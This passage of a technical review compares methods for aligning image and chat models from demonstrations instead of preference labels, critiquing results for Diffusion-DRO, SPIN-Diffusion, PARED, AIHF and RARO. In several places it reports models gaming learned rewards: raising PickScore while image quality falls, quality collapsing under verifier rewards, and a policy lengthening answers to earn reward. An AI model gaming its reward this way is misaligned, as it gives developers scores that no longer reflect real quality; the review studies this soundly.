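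Diffusion-DPO takes its negatives, the rejected images, from a fixed dataset, and other models often generated them. They may show faults that the current policy doesn't have and miss the ones it does. But they reflect a human judgement and provide a gradient from the first update. Diffusion-DRO always generates its negatives from the current policy, but nobody has judged them worse than the demonstrations.

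According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO uses preference labels but takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising runs. Like Diffusion-DRO, SPIN-Diffusion needs only good images. It trains in several stages, using an earlier checkpoint to produce the negatives.

Diffusion-DRO needs no rejected images from people or from a dataset, but its loss does need negative examples, and the policy has to generate new ones for every update. Wu and colleagues write that their approach "eliminates the reliance on negative samples", but refer in their abstract to "online policy-generated negative samples". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to collected data.

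## Does it beat direct preference methods on images?

Wu and colleagues tested Diffusion-DRO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model. They took their demonstrations from Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 960,000 comparisons in which people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. They scored the roughly one million images with HPSv2, an automatic scorer, and kept the 500 with the highest scores, without using the individual choices.

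Wu and colleagues tested the models on 500 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set and 3,200 from the HPDv2 benchmark, which covers anime, concept art, paintings and photographs. Each model made five images per prompt, and the comparison used the one with the median PickScore. PickScore and ImageReward predict which image people would prefer, the Aesthetic score rates visual appeal, and the CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. They left HPSv2 out of these comparisons because they had already used it to choose the demonstrations.

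### Results by automatic score and by human vote

The table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic prompts for which Diffusion-DRO's image scored higher than the other method's. Diffusion-KTO is related to Diffusion-DPO but learns from separate sets of good and bad images instead of pairs.

| Rival | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 48.4 |
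| SFT on the same 500 images | 71.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 41.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO, started from the SFT model | 64.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 74.2 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 42.2 |
| Diffusion-KTO, started from the SFT model | 70.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 58.2 |

The results on the HPDv2 prompts are all within five points of these, and the winners are the same.

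Diffusion-DRO loses only on CLIP, narrowly to the base model and more clearly to Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO. SFT also lowers the CLIP score. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on the demonstrations moves the model away from what its text encoder, which it shares with CLIP, learned in pretraining. But Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO change the model too, and both raise its average CLIP score. The small number of demonstrations is a likelier cause, since CLIP scores rose when Wu and colleagues used more images. The scores also depended on which scorer chose the images. With 500 images picked by PickScore, Diffusion-DRO beat the base model in CLIP score on 58.6% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts and beat Diffusion-DPO on 51.8%, but it still lost to Diffusion-DPO on the HPDv2 prompts.

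Wu and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each comparison they drew 60 HPDv2 prompts, collected 35 votes per prompt and took the majority. Diffusion-DRO won 75% of the prompts against the base model, 66.67% against Diffusion-KTO and 56.67% against Diffusion-DPO, where the KTO and DPO models both started from the SFT model. The Diffusion-DPO result is 34 prompts out of 60, and a fair coin would give at least 34 heads in 60 tosses about 18% of the time. The study therefore shows an improvement over the base model but does not establish one over Diffusion-DPO. It did not compare Diffusion-DRO with SFT or SPIN-Diffusion.

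### Preference labels enter through the choice of images

Diffusion-DRO trains without preference pairs, but it still depends on preference labels. Wu and colleagues used HPSv2, a reward model, to pick the top 0.05% of a large collection, then trained the policy to imitate that selection. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are all Bradley–Terry models trained on human comparisons. Diffusion-DRO does have an advantage over RLHF, because the policy cannot exploit errors in the reward model during training.

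The scorer used to select demonstrations also affects the evaluation. When demonstrations were selected with PickScore instead of HPSv2, Diffusion-DRO's average PickScore rose from 21.52 to 21.76, while its average HPSv2 score fell from 28.49 to 28.38. Wu and colleagues removed the most direct effect by leaving the selecting scorer out of the comparison. However, the remaining preference scorers were trained on similar human judgements, so they are likely to give high scores to some of the same image qualities.

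A cleaner test of IRL would use demonstrations that don't depend on a preference model, such as one illustrator's portfolio. Wu and colleagues suggest the method could learn an individual's taste from images that rank highly for that person, but they did not test this.

### SFT on the same images closes most of the gap

The average scores on the Pick-a-Pic test set show how much of the improvement comes from the 500 images themselves:

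| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.68 | 26.88 | 5.93 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.00 | 27.22 | 5.96 | 0.34 |
| SFT | 21.24 | 28.11 | 6.34 | 0.76 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 28.08 | 6.35 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion-DRO | 21.52 | 28.49 | 6.40 | 0.85 |

SFT achieves about two-thirds of Diffusion-DRO's improvement in PickScore, three-quarters in HPSv2 and nearly nine-tenths in the other two scores. It also beats the released Diffusion-DPO model on all four. Much of the 78.4% win rate against Diffusion-DPO therefore comes from a well-chosen training set, not the IRL objective. The 64.0% win rate against the Diffusion-DPO version that started from the SFT model is a fairer comparison, because both models learned from the 500 images.

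The remaining advantage over SFT is probably real, at least by these scores. Wu and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint with the best PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test set, which if anything favours SFT, and Diffusion-DRO still won on 71.2% of the prompts. The CLIP scores are consistent with the threshold causing this advantage. SFT lowered the average CLIP score from 0.337 to 0.329, perhaps because it overfitted to 500 images, whereas Diffusion-DRO ended at 0.339.

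### SPIN-Diffusion

Yuan and colleagues had already trained an image model without rejected images in 2024. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, adapts the text self-play method SPIN to denoising paths. Its demonstrations are the preferred images from the original Pick-a-Pic dataset, so it also relies on human labels, and more directly than Diffusion-DRO does.

The efficient version that Yuan and colleagues used has the same loss as Diffusion-DPO, but it replaces the rejected image with one generated by the previous round's model and uses that model as the reference.

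The opponent stays fixed throughout a round, so the generated images contribute to the gradient, unlike in Diffusion-DRO as Wu and colleagues ran it. Yuan and colleagues used three rounds of 50, 500 and 200 updates. When they extended the first round instead of starting a second, PickScore fell, which suggests replacing the opponent matters.

They tested on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and kept the best of five images for each, so their scores are higher than Wu and colleagues' for the same base model:

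| Model | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 0.270 | 5.77 | 0.82 |
| SFT on preferred images | 21.45 | 0.275 | 5.95 | 1.11 |
| Diffusion-DPO, their own training run | 21.89 | 0.275 | 5.89 | 1.05 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 0.273 | 6.12 | 1.01 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 0.275 | 6.24 | 1.11 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 0.276 | 6.25 | 1.12 |

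After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion beat this Diffusion-DPO model on 62.4% of prompts by PickScore, 56.2% by HPS, 55.8% by ImageReward and 86.8% by the Aesthetic score. The Aesthetic result is the weakest evidence of the four. Yuan and colleagues checked the scorers against human choices on a sample of 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, and the Aesthetic score was higher for the image people preferred only 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. PickScore matched the human choice 74.1% of the time, but it had been trained on the same dataset.

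In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) later tested the released SPIN-Diffusion model against an online form of Diffusion-DPO. In the online form, the model generates eight images per prompt, and five scorers rank them to determine the preferred and rejected images. The table gives each method's win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP | Average |
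|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN-Diffusion | 81.3 | 85.4 | 77.4 | 69.9 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Online Diffusion-DPO | 77.4 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 74.8 |

Online DPO had an advantage in this comparison because the same five scorers labelled its training pairs and scored the results. SPIN-Diffusion still led on two of the five. It was weak on CLIP, as Wu and colleagues also found for Diffusion-DRO.

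Hu and colleagues also ran SFT on the best of eight images generated by the model, but the average win rate was 50.9%, which is no improvement. They attribute this to the poor quality of the training images, which they generated in only ten denoising steps to save time.

### The advantage may not carry over to better models

The source of the demonstrations matters even more when the base model is stronger. According to Yuan and colleagues, the images in Pick-a-Pic came from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from a test version of SDXL, its larger successor. Many of the demonstrations therefore come from a better model than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not from a better model than SDXL.

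*ToPO* (2026), which proposes a version of Diffusion-DPO that gives some parts of an image more weight than others, includes results for both base models on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Method | PickScore, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.54 | 21.87 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| SFT on preferred images | 21.18 | 21.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.95 | 22.26 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

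SFT beats Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Diffusion-DPO wins on SDXL, where SFT makes the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. A model gains little from imitating images that are no better than its own. Preference pairs can still help in that case, because the model can learn what makes one mediocre image better than another.

Diffusion-DRO is so close to SFT that it may well show the same reversal without better demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and neither *ToPO* nor Hu and colleagues included Diffusion-DRO in their comparisons. Hu and colleagues trained SDXL, but without a SPIN-Diffusion version. These older models are still commonly used. For example, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

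### A learned discriminator on Stable Diffusion 3

The closest test of IRL on a newer model uses an explicit reward. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO against a discriminator, much as Ho and Ermon trained simulated robots. In one version of their method, Adv-GRPO, the discriminator is a small classifier trained with a hinge loss on top of DINO, a frozen general-purpose vision network. The demonstrations were eight reference images per prompt from a stronger image model, Qwen-Image, so this too is imitation of a better model, but no preference scorer had to choose the images.

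Twelve evaluators compared outputs on 100 prompts per setting. They preferred the DINO version to the base model for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to SFT in over 70% for both aesthetics and image quality. This is better evidence for learning a reward from demonstrations than Diffusion-DRO provides, because people judged the outputs and the comparison included SFT. Mao and colleagues also found that 200 reference images worked about as well as 1,000.

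Automatic scores are less favourable. The DINO version raised accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 69%, and SFT reached 68%. Training directly on a text-recognition reward with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image models, reached 91%. Learning what good pictures look like in general apparently does little to improve a narrow skill that a program can check.

Mao and colleagues' other experiment casts doubt on comparisons based on PickScore. Flow-GRPO, with PickScore as its reward, raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, but evaluators rated its images lower in quality than the base model's. Mao and colleagues then used PickScore as the discriminator, retraining it on references and samples whenever the samples began to outscore the references. The resulting model had almost the same PickScore, 22.78, but evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. Diffusion-DRO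 never optimised PickScore directly, so its scores should be more trustworthy than Flow-GRPO's, but they can't replace a larger user study.

*AdvDMD* (2026) develops the same idea for models that generate an image in a few steps. Its discriminator examines noisy intermediate images instead of finished ones.

### What reward-based training now achieves

Reward-based methods have improved quickly on newer models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right attributes, from 63% to 95%. Text-rendering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later variant at 97% on GenEval with the same model. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reached 95% in 1,800 training steps, about a third as many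 as Flow-GRPO needed. In comparison, Mao and colleagues' DINO discriminator raised GenEval accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3 from 61% to 69%.

These gains come from verifiers and don't show that the pictures look better. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) found that image quality collapsed severely when two of the fastest methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, were used to train models to render text. Learned preference rewards can fail in the same way. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), images became visibly worse as scores from ordinary preference models rose, while a reward based on written criteria held up better.

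Developers of leading image models combine several rewards to limit such failures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million human votes between images from more than 100 generators, collected from April 2025 to June 2026. That reward covers general appeal but does not explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt. Two more scores reward requested content and penalise unwanted additions, and a fourth component penalises known ways of exploiting the other rewards.

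## Can demonstrations replace preference labels for chat assistants?

No program can check most of what a chat assistant writes, so developers have relied on preference labels to judge which answers are better. Demonstrations are often easier to get. A company may already have transcripts of its best support staff, and a hospital has records of what its doctors prescribed. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, give similar examples and add that an organisation can train on such data without showing it to outside annotators.

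### Rewards that recognise the author

One way to get a reward from demonstrations is to train a discriminator to tell them from the model's own samples, as Ho and Ermon did for simulated robots. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this can go wrong when the demonstrations come from a source other than the model being trained. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a small model wrote the samples, the discriminator can tell them apart by GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting, without learning which answers are helpful. A policy trained on that reward would copy the verbs and formatting. Sun and van der Schaar expect the problem to get worse if the samples come from the SFT model. SFT has already removed much of the difference in quality, so differences in authorship make up more of what remains.

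They solve this by leaving the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the SFT model's outputs, as positive examples, from the initial model's. Both models are versions of the same network and their outputs are similar in most ways, so the differences should reflect the effect of SFT.

With unlimited data, the log-odds of this classifier would be

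$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is the SFT model's implicit reward with $\beta=1$. An answer with a probability of 3% under the SFT model and 1% under the initial model would score 1.1. Anyone with both models could compute this ratio without training a classifier. Choosing among the SFT model's answers by this score favours the ones that SFT made much more likely, so it goes further in the direction that SFT had already taken. A trained classifier only approximates the ratio, which may be an advantage if it picks up patterns common to many good answers.

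Sun and van der Schaar used the reward for best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward. No reinforcement learning is involved. They took prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The models were GPT-2 for the first task and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the second. For comparison, they trained another reward model on preference pairs. GPT-4 then judged the selected answers:

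| Best-of-N with the demonstration reward, against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, harmlessness | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Best-of-N with the preference reward, harmlessness | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| SFT model, helpfulness | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Best-of-N with the preference reward, helpfulness | 32% | 30% | 38% |

The demonstration reward did better than the preference reward on one task and slightly worse on the other. Publicly available reward models also scored the answers selected by the classifier trained on SFT outputs higher than those selected by either classifier trained on the demonstrations.

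The models were small even for 2024, and GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. The comparison also does not separate the kind of data from its source, since one reward was learned from GPT-4's answers and the other from preferences between weaker models' answers. DPO likewise worked better with GPT-4's answers as the preferred outputs and the initial model's as the rejected ones than with the original preference pairs.

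### Training the reward and the policy in turns

A classifier trained only once becomes outdated as the policy changes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore run several rounds of what is essentially reward-learning fine-tuning, fitting the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The method's developers had run only one round.

The first test was on summaries. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, already trained by RLHF on human preferences, wrote 10,000 demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter model to learn from. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after the IRL rounds. The reward model had never seen human comparisons of summaries, but its accuracy on them also rose from round to round.

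This is the most direct evidence that a reward fitted to demonstrations can reflect human preferences. But the demonstrator had been trained on human comparisons of summaries, so the reward model may have recovered preferences that the demonstrator learned through RLHF. It is therefore unclear whether demonstrations written by people would have worked as well.

The second test started from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model and used the UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues updated the policy with an online form of DPO, in which the learned reward model labels pairs of the policy's own answers. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known and guessing scores 50%. SPIN has no separate reward model, so they used its implicit reward.

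| Reward | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Separate reward model, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Separate reward model, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

SPIN's implicit reward performs worse than random guessing on average. It was trained only to separate the demonstrations from one model's answers, which apparently did little to help it compare answers from other sources. The separate reward model performs much better, except on safety, where it performs at chance. A dataset of ordinary helpful dialogues presumably contains few refusals, so a reward model trained on it can learn little about when refusing is right. Developers can deliberately include such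 cases in preference pairs.

The policies differ less than the rewards. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the starting model averaged 60.0, SPIN 59.8 after two rounds, and the policy trained with a separate reward model 62.8. SPIN's deficit comes mainly from school mathematics, where its score fell from 39.9 to 24.8. SPIN also learns only from demonstrations, so these results show that training a separate reward model makes better use of demonstrations, but they don't compare that method with training on preference labels.

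### PARED: a reward made of eight named features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit what the reward can depend on. Their method is PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It reduces every answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, from Gemma 3 27B, a large language model
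- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model finds by grouping words that tend to occur together
- the length in tokens

After rescaling, the discriminator sees these eight features, their squares and the products of every two of them, which makes 44 quantities. If $u(y)$ lists them, the discriminator and the reward are

$$D(y)=\sigma\big(w\cdot u(y)+b\big),\qquad r(y)=\log D(y).$$

This is logistic regression, so its coefficients show how the reward depends on each feature. With only 44 coefficients, the reward is too restricted for the method to reduce to SFT, as maximum-likelihood IRL can. But the reward also can't capture anything about the demonstrations that the features leave out, such as their tone.

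Ho and Ermon's reward would be $-\log(1-D)$ in this notation. The choice of $\log D$ changes which improvements matter most:

| Estimated chance that an expert wrote it | $\log D$ (PARED) | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.30 |

Most of the gain with $\log D$ comes from fixing answers that look clearly unlike an expert's, while the other form mainly rewards making passable answers look even more expert.

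Training begins with a discriminator fitted to the demonstrations and to samples from the starting policy. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. Gemma 3 27B scores them, and the program computes the other six features.
3. The discriminator is fitted again. Half the weight goes to the original data and half to answers from the last 30 steps, together with the demonstrations for the same prompts.
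4. GRPO updates the policy with $\log D$ as the reward and a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$.

Refitting the discriminator takes little computation because it is small. Refitting matters because a policy trained against a frozen discriminator learned to earn reward by writing longer and longer answers.

If the averages of all 44 quantities are the same for demonstrations and samples, the discriminator can only guess. PARED therefore matches average features, as Abbeel and Ng did, but also includes squares and products. This lets it distinguish an expert whose answers are all of medium length from a policy that alternates between very short and very long ones.

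### How PARED compares with SFT and DPO

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from the Anthropic dataset twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. It learned to serve both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It saw every pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed. The table gives the percentage of wins among the untied pairs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

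| Method | From the starting model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0 (75.7–81.9) | |
| DPO | 46.9 (42.4–51.5) | 82.0 (78.9–84.7) |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward | 72.4 (68.5–75.9) | 73.8 (70.4–77.0) |
| PARED | 72.1 (68.4–75.5) | 85.8 (83.0–88.2) |

PARED works best here when applied after SFT, where it has the highest win rate for both audiences, at 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children. Without SFT, it does worse than SFT alone. In one test conversation set up for a child, the user asks about using a pipe and then an animal as a weapon. The starting model lists ways to use the pipe. The SFT model refuses and suggests talking to a trusted adult. After PARED, the model also suggests physical activity and writing down the feelings.

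The lead over DPO is less certain, because the intervals overlap. If both methods were equally good, a gap of this size or larger would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs or any bias in the judge. The methods also differed in computation, since DPO went through 4,000 stored pairs once, while PARED generated and scored about 80,000 new answers.

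The DPO baseline used no preference labels. Its preferred outputs were GPT-5.1's demonstrations, and its rejected outputs were saved answers from a Qwen policy, much as in SPIN. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning from demonstrations and does not test either against DPO trained on judged pairs.

The 46.9% for DPO without SFT may also be a poor measure of the method. DPO's learning rate was hundreds of times lower than SFT's, and 43% of its comparisons ended in ties, compared with 17% for SFT. This suggests that training had barely changed the model.

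It is unclear why PARED still helps after SFT. By then the discriminator could hardly distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations, and when given one of each, it scored the demonstration higher only 52% of the time. During PARED training, the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled while the judged quality rose, so the gain cannot come simply from closer imitation of these features. The discriminator may keep rewarding higher helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while its other terms stop the policy from raising them too far. This is a guess, but it would fit the 73.8% for optimising the two scores alone, which is worse than SFT.

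PARED still beat SFT with only 500 demonstrations, winning 64.6% without SFT and 65.5% with it, against 57.9% for SFT alone. Training directly on Gemma's scores had reached 72.4% with no demonstrations, but that run trained on 4,000 prompts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to PARED.

### Preference knowledge comes in through the scorer

Two of PARED's eight features are Gemma 3 27B's ratings of how helpful and harmless an answer is. These ratings bring in outside knowledge about preferences, because Gemma is a chat model whose developers used human feedback. The demonstrations only determine how much weight the ratings get. The demonstrations also bring in such knowledge, though less directly, because GPT-5.1, which generated them, was also trained with human feedback. Wiliński and colleagues correctly claim only that PARED needs no task-specific preference labels. They also list the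 lack of human-written demonstrations as a limitation, despite the paper's title.

The transfer tests help separate the two sources of knowledge. One used Gemma 3 4B as the policy, with the same prompts and demonstrations. In the other, Qwen learned from 4,000 demonstrations that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The percentages are again each model's win rate against its own starting point.

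| Method | Gemma, Anthropic prompts | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| PARED | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then PARED | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 27B's scores as the reward | 68.4 | |
| SFT, then Gemma 27B's scores | 75.9 | |

PARED improved on SFT in both settings, although on UltraFeedback it did at least as well without SFT first. With Gemma as the policy, however, training directly on the two scores beat PARED by 14 points or more from either starting point, and the intervals do not overlap. Learning the score weights from demonstrations helped after SFT on Qwen, made no difference without SFT, and did worse than a plain average on Gemma. Some of PARED's success probably comes from a good judge among its features. Results for a version without the two scores would show how much the demonstrations contribute by themselves.

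Wiliński and colleagues also used the reward, without any training, to choose among answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For each prompt they drew 16 answers and compared the one with the highest reward to another picked at random. The highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the untied comparisons (54.4–61.9), a modest gain. For adults it won 54.1%, which is not clearly better than chance.

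Yet the same discriminator was good at telling demonstrations from samples, scoring the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the 16 answers being too similar. The explanation Sun and van der Schaar would give also has some support. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the expert instructions and one with neutral instructions, the figure fell to 68%. Much of what the discriminator detects therefore seems to be who wrote an answer, even though it is given only eight features.

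### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

When developers have both demonstrations and preference pairs, standard RLHF fits the reward model only to the pairs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

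$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y_E\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty. The first term is maximum-likelihood IRL and the second is the ordinary reward-model objective. The number $w$ sets the balance.

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. Each reward update uses two pairs, a demonstration with a fresh sample from the policy and a preferred response with a rejected one, and widens the reward gap within each pair. With $w=0$, the method no longer uses the demonstrations and becomes RLHF. If the reward is written as a log ratio of policies, the same objective becomes DPO plus an SFT loss or, with a slightly different first term, DPO plus SPIN.

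Li and colleagues explain the advantage over separate stages with a simple model, in which the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers. SFT reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations. RLHF then multiplies these by the proportions that the preference data implies, and renormalises. Joint training with $w=1$ takes a weighted average of the two instead, with more weight on the larger dataset. With two answers, this amounts to pooling the counts:

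| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Answer 1 under RLHF | Answer 1 under joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 give answer 1 | Answer 1 wins 1 of 5 | 27% | 58% |
| 60 of 100 give answer 1 | Answer 1 wins 20 of 100 | 27% | 40% |
| 60 of 100 give answer 1 | Answer 1 wins 60 of 100 | 69% | 60% |

The first row shows that when the stages are separate, five comparisons are enough to override what the model learned from a hundred demonstrations, because RLHF optimises the learned reward without accounting for how little data it was fitted to. The comparisons hardly change the result of joint training.

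The case for joint training is less clear in the second row. Raters prefer answer 2 in 80 of 100 direct comparisons, yet the policy still gives answer 1 in 40% of cases. Averaging treats demonstrations and comparisons as evidence of the same preferences, which makes sense if the people who write answers choose among them as raters do. But if people can recognise better answers than they can write, the comparisons should be able to outweigh the demonstrations. A developer can lower $w$ to allow this, or keep RLHF and raise $\beta$ when comparisons are few.

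Li and colleagues' robot experiments resemble the first row. They trained simulated robots with demonstrations from a fully trained policy and preference pairs from worse policies. The preference reward was therefore trained only on mediocre behaviour, and RLHF failed to improve on the supervised policy it started from. Joint training did considerably better, even though it started from a random policy.

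One language test of joint training used Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and took 10,000 preferred outputs from the Anthropic dataset as demonstrations. An independent reward model scored joint training above RLHF from either of two SFT starting points, and the policy moved less far from its starting model. A larger test started from the Mistral SFT model and used about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues and 61,000 preference pairs. Joint training and both of its DPO-like variants beat Zephyr, a DPO-trained version of the same model, on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The joint reward model also did better on RewardBench than one trained only on preferences, especially on reasoning. Joint training takes more computation because the reward model needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training.

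*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; published version) reports the largest gains when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other. A developer with many demonstrations and few preference labels is in that position.

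## Can demonstrations replace a verifier for reasoning, code and writing?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers mostly train them with RLVR. RLVR suits maths and programming, where a program can check the result. No program can reliably judge the quality of a poem or a grant proposal, but good examples of both are easy to find. IRL could learn a reward from these examples. SFT uses the same examples with much less effort, so the case for IRL depends on whether it can learn something from them that SFT cannot.

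### Why SFT on answers does not train reasoning

Most demonstrations contain a finished answer and none of the thinking behind it. Write $z$ for a reasoning trace, the text that a model produces before its answer $y$. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

SFT ought to raise the logarithm of this sum for the expert's answer $y_E$. But there are far too many traces to add up: Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, allow 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The gradient is no easier to compute:

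$$\nabla\log\pi(y_E\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(z\mid x,\,y_E)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(z,y_E\mid x)\big].$$

This average runs over traces that end in the expert's answer, and finding such traces is the very skill the model lacks.

Ordinary SFT on answers omits the reasoning trace, so the model learns to answer immediately. Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must make 24 from four numbers. After SFT, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 40.7% of the puzzles whether the limit was 256 or 4,096 tokens.

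They also tried two workarounds. In rationalisation, the untrained model writes an explanation for each expert answer and is then trained on both with SFT. This reached only 12.5%. RL-Logit samples a trace and rewards it by the probability the model then assigns to the expert's answer. If the reward is the log probability, the average reward is a lower bound on the log of the sum above, by Jensen's inequality. RL-Logit reached 2.2%, against 2.0% for the untrained model. A puzzle can have several solutions, and RL-Logit gives little reward to a trace that leads to a different one from the expert's.

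SFT has the same problem, since a policy that always gives a correct answer other than the expert's has perfect accuracy but the worst possible likelihood. According to *Entropy Regularization* (2026), Joshi and colleagues proved an impossibility result for this kind of training, whose objective differs from maximising a verifier's pass rate. They argue for learning the verifier, although their algorithm generally needs too much computation to run.

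IRL avoids the sum over traces because its reward scores only the answer. Summing over traces leaves the exponential formula for the best policy unchanged, so the reward's gradient is still the difference between a term for the demonstrations and a term for the generated samples, and computing it requires only their answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the traces, since a policy-gradient step raises the probability of every token in a well-rewarded output, including those in the trace.

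Maximum-likelihood IRL with an unrestricted reward has the same optimum as SFT, both for models that answer directly and for reasoning models. But the SFT gradient can't be computed for reasoning models, which gives IRL a practical advantage that it lacks elsewhere.

### RARO: one model as policy and discriminator

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO, for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. A single language model plays both the policy and the discriminator. Each training step goes as follows:

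1. The policy writes 16 outputs per question, each with a trace and an answer.
2. The discriminator gets the question, the expert's answer and one generated answer. It writes its own reasoning, then names the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. Both roles earn a reward that depends on the verdict.
4. GRPO updates the shared model on both kinds of output together, with a KL penalty.

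For maths problems the rewards are:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
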